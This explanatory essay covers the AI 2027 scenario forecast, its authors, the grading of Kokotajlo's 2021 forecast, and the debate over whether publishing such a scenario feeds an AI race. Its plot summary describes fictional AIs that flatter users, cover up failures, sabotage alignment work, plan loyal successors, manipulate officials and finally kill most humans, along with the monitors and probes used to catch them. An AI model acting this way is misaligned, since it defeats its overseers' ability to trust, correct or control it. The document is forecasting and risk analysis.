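# Why the authors of AI 2027 published a dated scenario, and how they answered the charge of feeding an AI race

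## What AI 2027 is and why publishing it was disputed

*AI 2027* (2025) is a forecast about artificial intelligence written as a story. It moves month by month from mid-2025 to October 2027, then splits into two endings that continue to 2030 and beyond. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it online on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They thought it plausible that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, would arrive by the end of the decade, and they wanted to show in detail how that might happen. They call this kind of work a scenario forecast, meaning one concrete sequence of dated events offered as one possible future among many. They chose 2027 for the title because it was the year they thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive, though their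 median estimates were somewhat later.

### The authors and their organisation

Kokotajlo, who leads the project, studied philosophy before he turned to AI. *AI 2027* is the sequel to his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast. OpenAI hired him in 2022 as a governance researcher. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, in a column that The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), reports that Kokotajlo spent part of his time there writing internal papers on how the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might unfold. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary and Roose calls it "a fuzzy term for human-level machine intelligence". The job also limited what Kokotajlo could speculate about in public, according to Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), so the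 promised sequel did not appear.

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. He refused, although this could have cost him about $2 million in OpenAI equity, which he confirmed in May 2024 that he still held. That June, he and other former employees signed an open letter demanding a "right to warn" the public about AI risks without reprisal. The episode improved his reputation considerably. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who made a small donation through the AI Futures Project's funding page (2025), cited among his reasons Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower who "tried to walk away from large amounts of money".

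Of the other authors, Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting contest. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and specialised in forecasting the supply of AI chips. These three and Kokotajlo wrote the content. Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to make it readable. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project writes that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours".

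The organisation's website currently lists seven staff and two main funders, the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund and an individual donor. Besides writing forecasts, the organisation runs four-hour tabletop exercises in which eight to fourteen people play presidents, company heads and AIs.

### The story up to October 2027

The story opens with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In mid-2025 they can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they fail often enough that few people rely on them. Specialised coding agents do better. OpenBrain, an American company the authors invented to avoid singling out a real one, decides to focus on building models that are good at AI research. By early 2026 its Agent-1 automates much routine coding, and the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half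 without AI. AI 2027 calls this an AI research progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers only progress from better methods, which the authors estimate is about half of all AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power.

China's leaders see that their country is falling behind in AI. China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and in mid-2026 its leaders begin to merge the country's best researchers into a collective under a fictional company called DeepCent. By the end of the year, AI has thrown the job market for junior programmers into turmoil, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington.

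In the scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027, a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Its safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and evade detection. The company keeps the model private. In February Chinese spies steal the model's weights, the enormous file of numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can run. The American president responds with cyberattacks that do little serious damage, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

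The plot then follows four milestones, which Kokotajlo wrote on a whiteboard for Roose as a chain of abbreviations. *AI 2027* defines and dates them as follows for the version in which nobody slows down.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
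| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all the intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

Agent-3 is the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which the authors equate to 50,000 copies of the world's best programmer, each sped up thirty times. Even so, the company's algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because coding is one part of research and the other parts hold it back. Then the AIs improve at those parts too. By June the speedup is tenfold, and most of the human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. By September, with Agent-4, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. Writers on AI call this an intelligence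 explosion, or takeoff, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The public sees little of it. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3, and investors rush to put billions into anything connected with AI.

Meanwhile the safety team is losing control of the models' goals. Aligning an AI means giving it the goals its developers intend, and an AI that ends up with different goals is misaligned. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written specification of how they should behave, but it cannot check whether a model has adopted the rules or only learned to appear as if it has. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up failures. With more training these incidents become rarer, but the researchers cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4 deliberately works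 against the company and plans to build a successor that will be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain.

The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. When the monitors add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, as though the undisturbed model had been quietly sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team wants to shelve the model, but OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times. After an outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives to run OpenBrain jointly. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

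### The two endings

Readers choose how the committee votes. It splits 6–4 either way.

In the race ending, the majority carries on. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 doesn't need to escape, because it is so good at office politics and lobbying that officials come to depend on it and give it more authority. They believe they are winning, so they refuse a treaty that a frightened Chinese government offers. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same case in Beijing about the United States. Both countries build robot factories and rapidly arm themselves. Their AIs, both misaligned, then arrange a peace under which a joint successor replaces them, and humans take this for a diplomatic triumph.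 In mid-2030 the successor decides that people are in its way and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the majority votes to reassess. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside experts. They question isolated copies of the model, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. The company starts again with a weaker model, Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it cannot plot unnoticed. By studying it, the researchers learn to train successors that have the intended goals.

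The delay lets DeepCent narrow the gap. In November 2027, to protect OpenBrain's lead, the president effectively closes the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The lead is still gone by December, but OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power and slowly pulls ahead again. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only a few months later than in the other branch, and unlike in that branch, it is obedient. China's AI is still secretly misaligned and betrays its own government in a deal with the United States. By about 2030 there is peace, poverty is disappearing, and countries are joining a world government that is obviously under American control.

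Even in this happier branch, a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI that now runs everything. Alexander wrote in the launch post that one could fairly call such a regime "technofeudalism". The authors recommend neither ending, but they think the vote to slow down is the better choice.

### Its readers, and the case for keeping quiet

Within a few weeks of publication, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to the AI Futures Project's post *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Team members gave talks at Harvard and at OpenAI, the company Kokotajlo had left. Over 2025 the site drew about 5 million visitors and 10 million page views, and the two most popular YouTube videos about the scenario have had roughly 9 million and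 4 million views. Vice President JD Vance also read it, as Axios noted in *First look* (2026).

Some early critics thought the forecast was wrong. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told Roose that it did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. Roose expected powerful AI soon but doubted that an AI with superhuman coding skills would go on to acquire all the others. He also warned that a forecast written as a story needs drama, so its writer may pass over duller outcomes, such as one in which AI mostly behaves well.

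A different objection came from people who shared the authors' fears: even if the forecast was right, publishing it could speed up the race. For years, many of those most worried about AI had preferred not to say publicly that AGI was near. Anyone who warns that a technology could give its owner decisive power is also, in effect, advertising it. An investor who believes the warning has a reason to fund the work, an ambitious engineer has a reason to start a rival company, and a government has a reason to get there before its enemies do. Each new competitor then makes it harder for the rest to be cautious. In the early 2010s, people spoke out against efforts to make AI more capable, and some of those who heard them concluded that companies doing this work must be tremendously important and that they should found one. The memory of this made people reluctant to speak publicly. Parts of the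 same mechanism appear in the plot of *AI 2027*, where investors pour in money once OpenBrain announces AGI, and Chinese hawks win their argument by pointing to a race that China is losing.

Some people in the same circles came to think that the community had become too reluctant to discuss AGI publicly. The public cannot prepare for something it has not heard about, and officials who have never thought about AGI may make their first decisions about it in an emergency. The AI Futures Project complained in its appeal for funds that many people in influential positions were "barely paying attention to AGI". The subject was also already public. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out in their introduction that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Those predictions weaken the case for saying nothing, but they do not settle whether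 a vivid, month-by-month account of two superpowers racing for superintelligence adds something harmful to what the companies were already saying.

The dispute over *AI 2027* is about what a dated story achieves that a vaguer warning does not, and whether the story does harm by encouraging the race it describes.

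## The 2021 forecast that AI 2027 continued

Kokotajlo had written one dated story about AI before *AI 2027*, and enough of it came true that people took the second one seriously. He posted the first story, *What 2026 looks like*, on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, almost sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wanted a collection of such stories for its discussions of strategy.

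### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the post for a workshop on vignettes, short accounts of how the future might go. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it was true and wrote what would follow in 2023, and continued year by year. He complained that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future. He wanted his trajectory to be as realistic as he could make it at that level of detail, though he fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly.

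He also thought that serious conversation about AI was too abstract. People argued about how fast AI would take off, or whether one power or several would control it, without describing any particular year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written "tales of doom" that people found useful, but they contained no dates or numbers. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, had asked for a trajectory that gave world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion, but could not write a plausible one himself unless the explosion was ridiculously fast.

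Kokotajlo found the forecast hard to write. He had to invent a great deal, and each time he asked himself what would really happen, he noticed how little he knew. In several places he kept a development he thought implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He also challenged anyone who later held the errors against him to produce an equally detailed forecast from 2021 that had done better.

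### The entries for 2022 to 2025

*What 2026 looks like* describes a 2022 in which the big companies have replaced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, with models of similar size that also handle images and video. Their chatbots are fun but erratic, and intellectuals consider them shallow. Programmers begin to link many model calls together, so that one plans a task and others do parts of it or check the result. Kokotajlo called these arrangements "bureaucracies"; people now call them agent frameworks. The dream in 2022 is an assistant that can buy a USB stick online when its owner asks.

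In the forecast, the hype is "insane" by 2023. The largest models have half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train, but they earn the money back within about a year. Investors fund many start-ups whose products mostly don't work yet. Almost half of the people who worry about AI risk expect some point of no return by 2030.

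In the forecast, 2024 is a lull. The hype fades, and companies refine their models instead of building much bigger ones. The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. New factories ease the chip shortage, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Developers get models to write notes to themselves as they work, but the models are easily distracted and drift into gibberish. Governments and political campaigns use AI to produce propaganda on a large scale, and technology companies train chatbots to nudge users towards approved opinions.

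In the forecast, an AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do in 2025. Developers have lost interest in making models bigger and want them to run for longer before answering. Safety researchers set traps to see whether AIs will betray people, and some AIs press a "kill all humans" button. Few people are shocked, because researchers can get an AI to do or say almost anything by contriving the right situation.

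### Scoring the claims

The *AI 2027* website credits Kokotajlo with predicting chain-of-thought reasoning, inference scaling, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. All four are in his 2021 post in some form, though some match more closely than others.

Inference scaling means spending more computation on each answer instead of on training. The forecast's 2025 entry describes it well, though it arrived slightly earlier, in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of this kind. The models in the forecast also write notes to themselves, a recognisable form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But Kokotajlo underrated this technique. He predicted that it would disappoint in 2024, and that year it made o1 much better at mathematics and programming.

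Kokotajlo's forecast put the export controls in 2024, but they came in October 2022. He gave them half a sentence and did not specify who would restrict what, so "sweeping" is a generous description. He was roughly right about training costs. Clara Collier, who interviewed him for the magazine Asterisk, counts this as a success (Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). She also credits his claim about revenue, since OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. She was struck, too, by his line that models would have trillions of parameters by 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with his earlier entries, which have half a trillion in 2023 and nothing substantially bigger in 2024.

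A broader grading appeared in February 2025, five weeks before *AI 2027*. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong member named Jonny picked 35 claims from the entries for 2022 to 2024. He scored each claim 0 if it was unambiguously wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if unambiguously right. The totals below correct an error in his addition.

| Jonny's mark | 2022 entry | 2023 entry | 2024 entry | All three |
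|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2) | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or near miss (1) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong (0) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, and was 54% over the three years. Jonny thought this was impressive for a story that Kokotajlo had offered as only one way things might go. He also rated how hard each prediction was, and none of the completely wrong ones was easy. He thought the worst were the predictions that hype would fade and that the chip shortage would end. He found that seven new chip factories had opened between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, but none could make the most advanced kind. It seemed to him that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on social ones and, if anything, underestimated the models.

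Jonny spent about an hour on the marking and went mostly by intuition. One of the claims that impressed him most was the figure of 5 × 10²⁵ calculations for the largest training run of 2024. As evidence he first cited a model that had used 3.5 × 10²⁴, about a fourteenth as many, but he changed the citation after a commenter pointed out that Grok-2 came much closer. He was equally impressed by the forecast that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. Collier counted this forecast as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

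Some claims were too vague to score with confidence, such as "The hype is building" and the prediction that GPT-3 would be "finally obsolete" in 2022. When a reader disputed the GPT-3 prediction, Kokotajlo replied that hardly anyone had a reason to use the original GPT-3 any more, which is a defensible reading. He also admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

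The forecast's clearest failure is its prediction about propaganda, which takes up much of the 2024 entry. "I think I basically missed this," Kokotajlo told Collier, though he added that nobody outside the bot farms really knows how large the effect has been. He was also three years late in predicting when AI would play Diplomacy well. Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, though he recalled that it matched people only when they did not know they were facing an AI. He also assumed in passing that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election.

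### The 2026 entry and the real 2026

The last entry, for 2026, begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." Kokotajlo's timing was better than that of technology executives, who had promised useful agents for 2025. Axios called 2025 "the year of AI agents", as the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, an essay about why the agents fell short.

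Kokotajlo was wrong about how the assistants would come about. He thought developers would train language models on Diplomacy and then on more and more video games, and sell companions that could play and chat at the same time. Developers trained them on mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. Processing a video game in real time is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue. He told Collier that he should have done more of those calculations.

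The assistants in the 2021 forecast order toothpaste and comment on cover letters. Its 2026 entry never mentions programming, yet Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), names the "rise and quick takeover of coding agents" as a main event of early 2026. The omission is serious because the forecast supports *AI 2027*, where everything starts with AIs that can code.

The entry is more accurate about the economy. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, and the real number is above a billion. He also expected no visible acceleration of world GDP. He cited both forecasts to Collier as signs that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through the economy. He correctly predicted a chip shortage in 2026, but he expected the industry to catch up with demand before then, which it never did.

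Kokotajlo's political predictions were the least accurate. He expected that by 2026 the internet would have split into four territories, run by the Western Left, the Western Right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. American Mormons would have built a "Christian Coalition" network with its own email and payment system. Kokotajlo points out that Elon Musk bought Twitter and that Donald Trump founded Truth Social, but plenty of left-wing users stayed on Twitter, and neither event depended on AI. Collier adds that chatbots from different companies, even Chinese ones, give much the same answers to many political questions. Americans do fight over what chatbots may say. Platformer's *11 predictions for 2026* mentions executive orders against "woke AI" and an attorney general who suggested that ChatGPT's criticism of Trump should be illegal.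 In Kokotajlo's 2021 post, the pressure comes instead from offended users who share screenshots.

The entry closes with what Kokotajlo called "chatbot class consciousness". In the forecast, users keep asking chatbots about their feelings and find flat denials boring, so companies end up with chatbots that talk about their pains and pleasures and call the system unjust. Companies did start with flat denials, and some have since moved away from them. Anthropic, for instance, wrote a long constitution to shape the character of its model Claude. But Collier thinks Anthropic acted from conviction rather than in response to customer demand, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He still values this part of the post because he only thought of the question when he reached that point in the story.

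### The chapter he deleted

Kokotajlo had intended to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." In the post he said he was publishing the first five years so that readers' comments could help him write the rest. In a review he added below the post after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that in his unfinished draft of 2027, AIs began to speed up their own development and took control from humans. He had found the takeover "difficult and confusing" to write and wanted to get the earlier years online. On the day *AI 2027* appeared, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*) that he had "basically chickened out" as the automation loop took off, and had deleted the last chapter.

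The cut changed how people read the post. Kokotajlo noticed that readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away found his story reasonable, apparently without seeing where it led. He therefore wrote in the review that its proper continuation was an AI takeover in 2027, with the singularity between 2027 and 2029. When he wrote the post, his median for advanced AI was about 2029. Readers who later admired the forecast were therefore judging only the lead-up to the event he cared about, because he had left out the event itself.

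Kokotajlo did not consider in *What 2026 looks like* whether publishing it might do harm. He asked for feedback and hoped that others would write vignettes too. The long argument beneath his review is about physics, mainly whether self-replicating machines could dismantle Mercury within a few years to build solar collectors around the sun. But in a 2025 reply to a LessWrong member, Thane (2025), Kokotajlo recalled that acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI had called the post "super helpful" and about right. If it already matched what they believed, it probably did little to change their plans.

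### How far one good forecast supports another

The printed version of *AI 2027* advertises the team's "excellent track record" and describes the 2021 post as having "aged remarkably well". Alexander went further in his launch post, writing that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing three errors. He also wrote that the post appeared two years before ChatGPT, overstating the gap by about eight months. When he told Patel that Kokotajlo had got it "almost exactly right", Kokotajlo objected that this was too much hype. Kokotajlo said he got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong, and that overall the post held up pretty well. Alexander brought up its "eerie accuracy" again in July 2026 to introduce the group's next scenario, a set of recommendations for governing AI. Skill at forecasting is weaker evidence for recommendations than for predictions, since a person can predict events well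 and still give poor advice.

There is also a selection problem. People asked Kokotajlo for a sequel because his first forecast had done well. Suppose that someone guessing has a one-in-twenty chance of doing as well as he did. If twenty people guess, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only three people guess, it is 14%. The number of competitors is unclear. Very few people in 2021 wrote year-by-year stories about AI in such detail, which is in Kokotajlo's favour, but a great many made predictions of some kind. Another LessWrong member published a timeline for 2022 to 2025 and graded it in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025). The member gave "probably D" to the first prediction, that a post written by AI would get at least thirty upvotes on the forum in 2022. Kokotajlo had predicted that an AI would write an even more popular post by 2025, and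 neither he nor Collier could remember one.

The grading was also not very independent of Kokotajlo. Jonny changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who went on to co-write *AI 2027*, though Lifland had not checked every claim and did not endorse every score. Jonny graded the forecast only up to 2024. For 2025 and 2026 Kokotajlo graded himself, with Collier asking the questions, and he sometimes remembered the forecast as more accurate than it was. He told her that he had predicted agents for 2025 that could use a computer, browse the web and run for long periods, but the 2025 entry has AIs that play Diplomacy, and working assistants arrive a year later. The 35 claims are also not independent, since anyone who was right that hype would build in 2022 had a good chance of being right that it would be higher in 2023. And Jonny had little to compare the result with. Under the same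 scheme Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness, against 1.43 for Kokotajlo, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Jonny called the comparison unfair.

Even if one accepts the grades, the reason for the forecast's accuracy matters. Thane asked whether Kokotajlo had been unusually good at predicting or had simply paid attention to the right things when almost nobody else did. Kokotajlo replied that paying such attention is how people make unusually good predictions. That is a fair answer for 2021, when few people outside the field followed language models closely. By 2025 many did, and Thane found *AI 2027* "very… ordinary" by comparison. If Kokotajlo's advantage came from noticing early, he had less of an advantage with *AI 2027*.

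The 2021 forecast is limited evidence for *AI 2027*, mainly because the two cover different kinds of change. Kokotajlo told Collier that the old forecast should raise people's confidence in the new one by an amount that is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He reasoned that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead but has more technological transitions to get right, including new architectures and the intelligence explosion. He told Thane that it felt more speculative to him than the 2021 post had, because the earlier post dealt with "pretty business-as-usual" growth. *AI 2027* itself separates its forecast up to 2026, which mostly extends straight lines on graphs of computing power and benchmark scores, from its forecast for 2027. It says the climb in 2027 from a competent research engineer to an AI better than humans at everything could go up to five times faster or slower than in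 the story.

The 2021 post is therefore decent evidence that Kokotajlo can extend technical trends for a few years. It is much weaker evidence for the parts of *AI 2027* about espionage, presidential decisions and robot factories, because he did worst on politics and industrial construction. It is no evidence for the account of AIs automating research, because he deleted that chapter before anyone could grade it. On technical trends, the 2021 post tended to underestimate AI, but *AI 2027* overestimated how fast it would advance in 2025. Progress that year ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

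## How the scenario was written and what the detail was for

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had written his 2021 forecast. The authors began with the months up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They write in the printed edition that they did this "many times" before they had a version they found plausible.

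The authors say they weren't aiming for any particular ending when they arrived at the race ending. They wrote the slowdown branch afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. That branch is open to Kokotajlo's own complaint in 2021 about authors who choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. They knew before they began it that it had to end better, so it deserves less weight as a forecast than the race ending.

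### Games, readers and a rewrite

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 of its authors' tabletop exercises, according to its website. Each exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose that month because it is the last point in the story where the team feels it is making anything like a robust prediction. After that, the team expects major governments to consider extreme moves.

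Players have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies. Most games end with superintelligence, but by different routes. In some games, the governments do nothing and the leading company takes power. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated into a third world war. The published story covers a much narrower range, since both its endings include a deal between the United States and China. In Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Kokotajlo conceded that events could very easily lead to war instead. He said the team would have portrayed a whole range of futures if they had infinite time, but they had the resources for two.

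More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. The people the authors thank include Gary Marcus and Steve Newman, who both later published long criticisms.

Alexander joined in October 2024, and the scenario he first read was "a giant, giant spreadsheet", he told Patel. He had thought about the subject for more than a decade, but a specific sequence of events made it far more concrete for him, and an arms race with China now seemed an obvious consequence. He turned the material into a story. On the website, a panel beside his text shows figures such as the progress multiplier and updates them as the reader scrolls. Separate research supplements present the forecasts behind the story, including those on timelines, computing power and security.

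### Contradictions that appear on paper

Lifland told the Lawfare podcast that the authors worked out what they expected by writing the scenario. Kokotajlo said that many people, himself included, had tried to write down their vague sense of the future and found that it was "actually just incoherent". Someone can believe that AI will soon do most programming, that programming is a large part of AI research, and that superintelligence is many decades off. They may not notice the tension between those beliefs until they have to write an entry for each year.

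Lifland had already tried this with other people. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (Lifland and Griffin, 2024) describes a workshop in which each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. Groups of three then read, discussed and revised one another's work. They asked, for example, when they would expect superintelligence if they saw a person's story come true up to a given stage. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. Lifland thought the main benefit was getting people to do something they had already wanted to do. Dean later helped run a version for a student AI safety group. The organisers dropped the probability questions and thought this improved the exercise.

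According to Kokotajlo, several people who tried such exercises shortened their timelines as a result. They listed the advances they expected in the near term, wrote the equivalent of "dot, dot, dot", and put superintelligence 15 years later. Then they looked at what AI could already do by the end of that list and could not see why superintelligence should take so much longer.

This is a good example of a hidden inconsistency, but it is weak evidence that short timelines are correct. A person who finds such an inconsistency can also resolve it by expecting less progress in the near term. Kokotajlo didn't say how many people changed their minds or by how much, and he didn't mention anyone who moved the other way. Lifland and Griffin's format may also have tilted the result, because everyone had to write a path to superintelligence without describing in the same detail a world where it fails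 to arrive.

### The steps between chatbots and superintelligence

Alexander had a different use for the detail. He told Patel that people hear company heads predict AGI in three years and superintelligence in five, and think it is crazy because the chatbots they know can do little more than a Google search. He wanted to provide the "transitional fossils" between those chatbots and superintelligence, like the remains of intermediate species that connect an animal to a very different ancestor. Kokotajlo saw the same gap in the specialist literature, where he found probability distributions, definitions of AGI and essays on whether to involve the government, but no concrete story of how it would all happen.

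The comparison with fossils slightly overstates the scenario's value as evidence, because a fossil shows that an animal existed, while Agent-2 and Agent-3 are invented. They can help a reader who says, "I can't imagine how we would get there from here", but they don't show that the path is likely.

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, doubts that the story even provides a path. He objects that each agent is more impressive than the last but that the authors never explain how anyone builds it. For instance, Agent-2 keeps improving by training on synthetic (AI-generated) data. Marcus accepts that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but he doesn't see how it could work for a question such as what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

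AI 2027 partly answers this objection. In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on AI research, and its models become good at it partly because programming gives them clear feedback. Alexander told Patel that the scenario focuses on coding because AIs that speed up AI research could then help to "mop up" the remaining abilities. Marcus's objection therefore applies mainly to the later steps, where the scenario depends on skill in fields with checkable answers leading to skill everywhere else.

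On the website, the authors also admit that they have set themselves "an impossible task". They compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, except that superhuman AI would be an even larger departure from the past. They still think the attempt is worthwhile, for the same reason that the American military games out a war over Taiwan. War games help planners find connections and problems they had overlooked, even if the games don't come true. But planners usually learn by playing many times and comparing the results, so the analogy fits the group's tabletop exercises better than a single published story.

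### Prizes and rival scenarios

The authors also wanted to give their critics something specific to dispute. Frazier, the host of the Lawfare podcast, complained that people had reduced the debate about AI to exchanging their "P-doom", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Two people can give the same number for incompatible reasons. Lifland hoped that readers of a scenario would instead name the part they disagreed with and explain why, or write their own, so that everyone could later compare the scenarios with what happened.

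The AI Futures Project offered $100 for any error a reader found, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It listed three earlier stories that would have met its standard, including *AI and Leviathan* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*.

Within three days, Yitz (2025) published a rival scenario, *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, which kept most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changed the politics. A trade war grows into a depression, and many AI companies collapse. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, where engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Replacements will take more than four years to build. By 2027 AI is slightly better than people at most work on a computer, but it speeds up research only threefold. Thousands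 of copies of the best Chinese model think so much alike that they are worth about ten very fast colleagues. The year ends with an AI winter approaching. Yitz meant "optimistic" partly as a joke and did not think this future was the most likely one.

The team was delighted that someone had taken up the challenge. It replied in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that all this could happen, and that such shocks were part of why its median dates were later than 2027. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have an independent 30% chance. A story made of the most likely events would include none of them, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A writer who picks the most likely outcome at every step will therefore describe a future with fewer shocks than we should expect. Since most such shocks would delay AI, the story will also tend to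 have AI advance too quickly.

Kokotajlo did not think Yitz's story met the bar for the prize. In the comments on *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, he called it the frontrunner in overall quality but complained that it stopped too soon. He wanted to know what would happen in 2028 and 2029 if the chip shortage prevented AGI in 2027, as well as when AGI would arrive and how that would turn out for humanity. The criticism is fair, though Kokotajlo had deleted his own last chapter in 2021. He added that very few people had taken up the offer.

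There were a few others, including an alternative branch by David Abecassis, who had given early feedback. A LessWrong member named Lunt responded to Alexander's invitation with *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which drew on experience using language models for real programming work. Unlike Yitz, Lunt disputed the technical premise, arguing that all the recent gains had come from making the models better at shallow thinking and that they remained terrible at deep thinking.

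The most systematic alternative was already under way when *AI 2027* came out. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research and whether many countries sign a binding safety agreement. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, they discarded those they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a story called "Plateau", in which AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow work.

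CFG's method makes it harder to overlook a whole class of futures, and each story can start from different assumptions. But CFG doesn't offer its scenarios as predictions. Its researchers left out worlds where powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse mattered more for policy, not because they thought such worlds unlikely. Readers therefore can't infer from CFG's selection which future is most probable, which is the question *AI 2027* tried to answer.

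Readers were more willing to dispute particular passages than to write whole scenarios. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its shared memory without fighting back, when such a capable AI should know that the safety team has caught it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it before publication. He replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might have acted before Agent-4 could find out. He also suggested that Wei Dai could treat the point as an objection to the plausibility of the slowdown ending. The objection depends on who knows what at a particular moment, so nobody could have raised it against a bare probability estimate.

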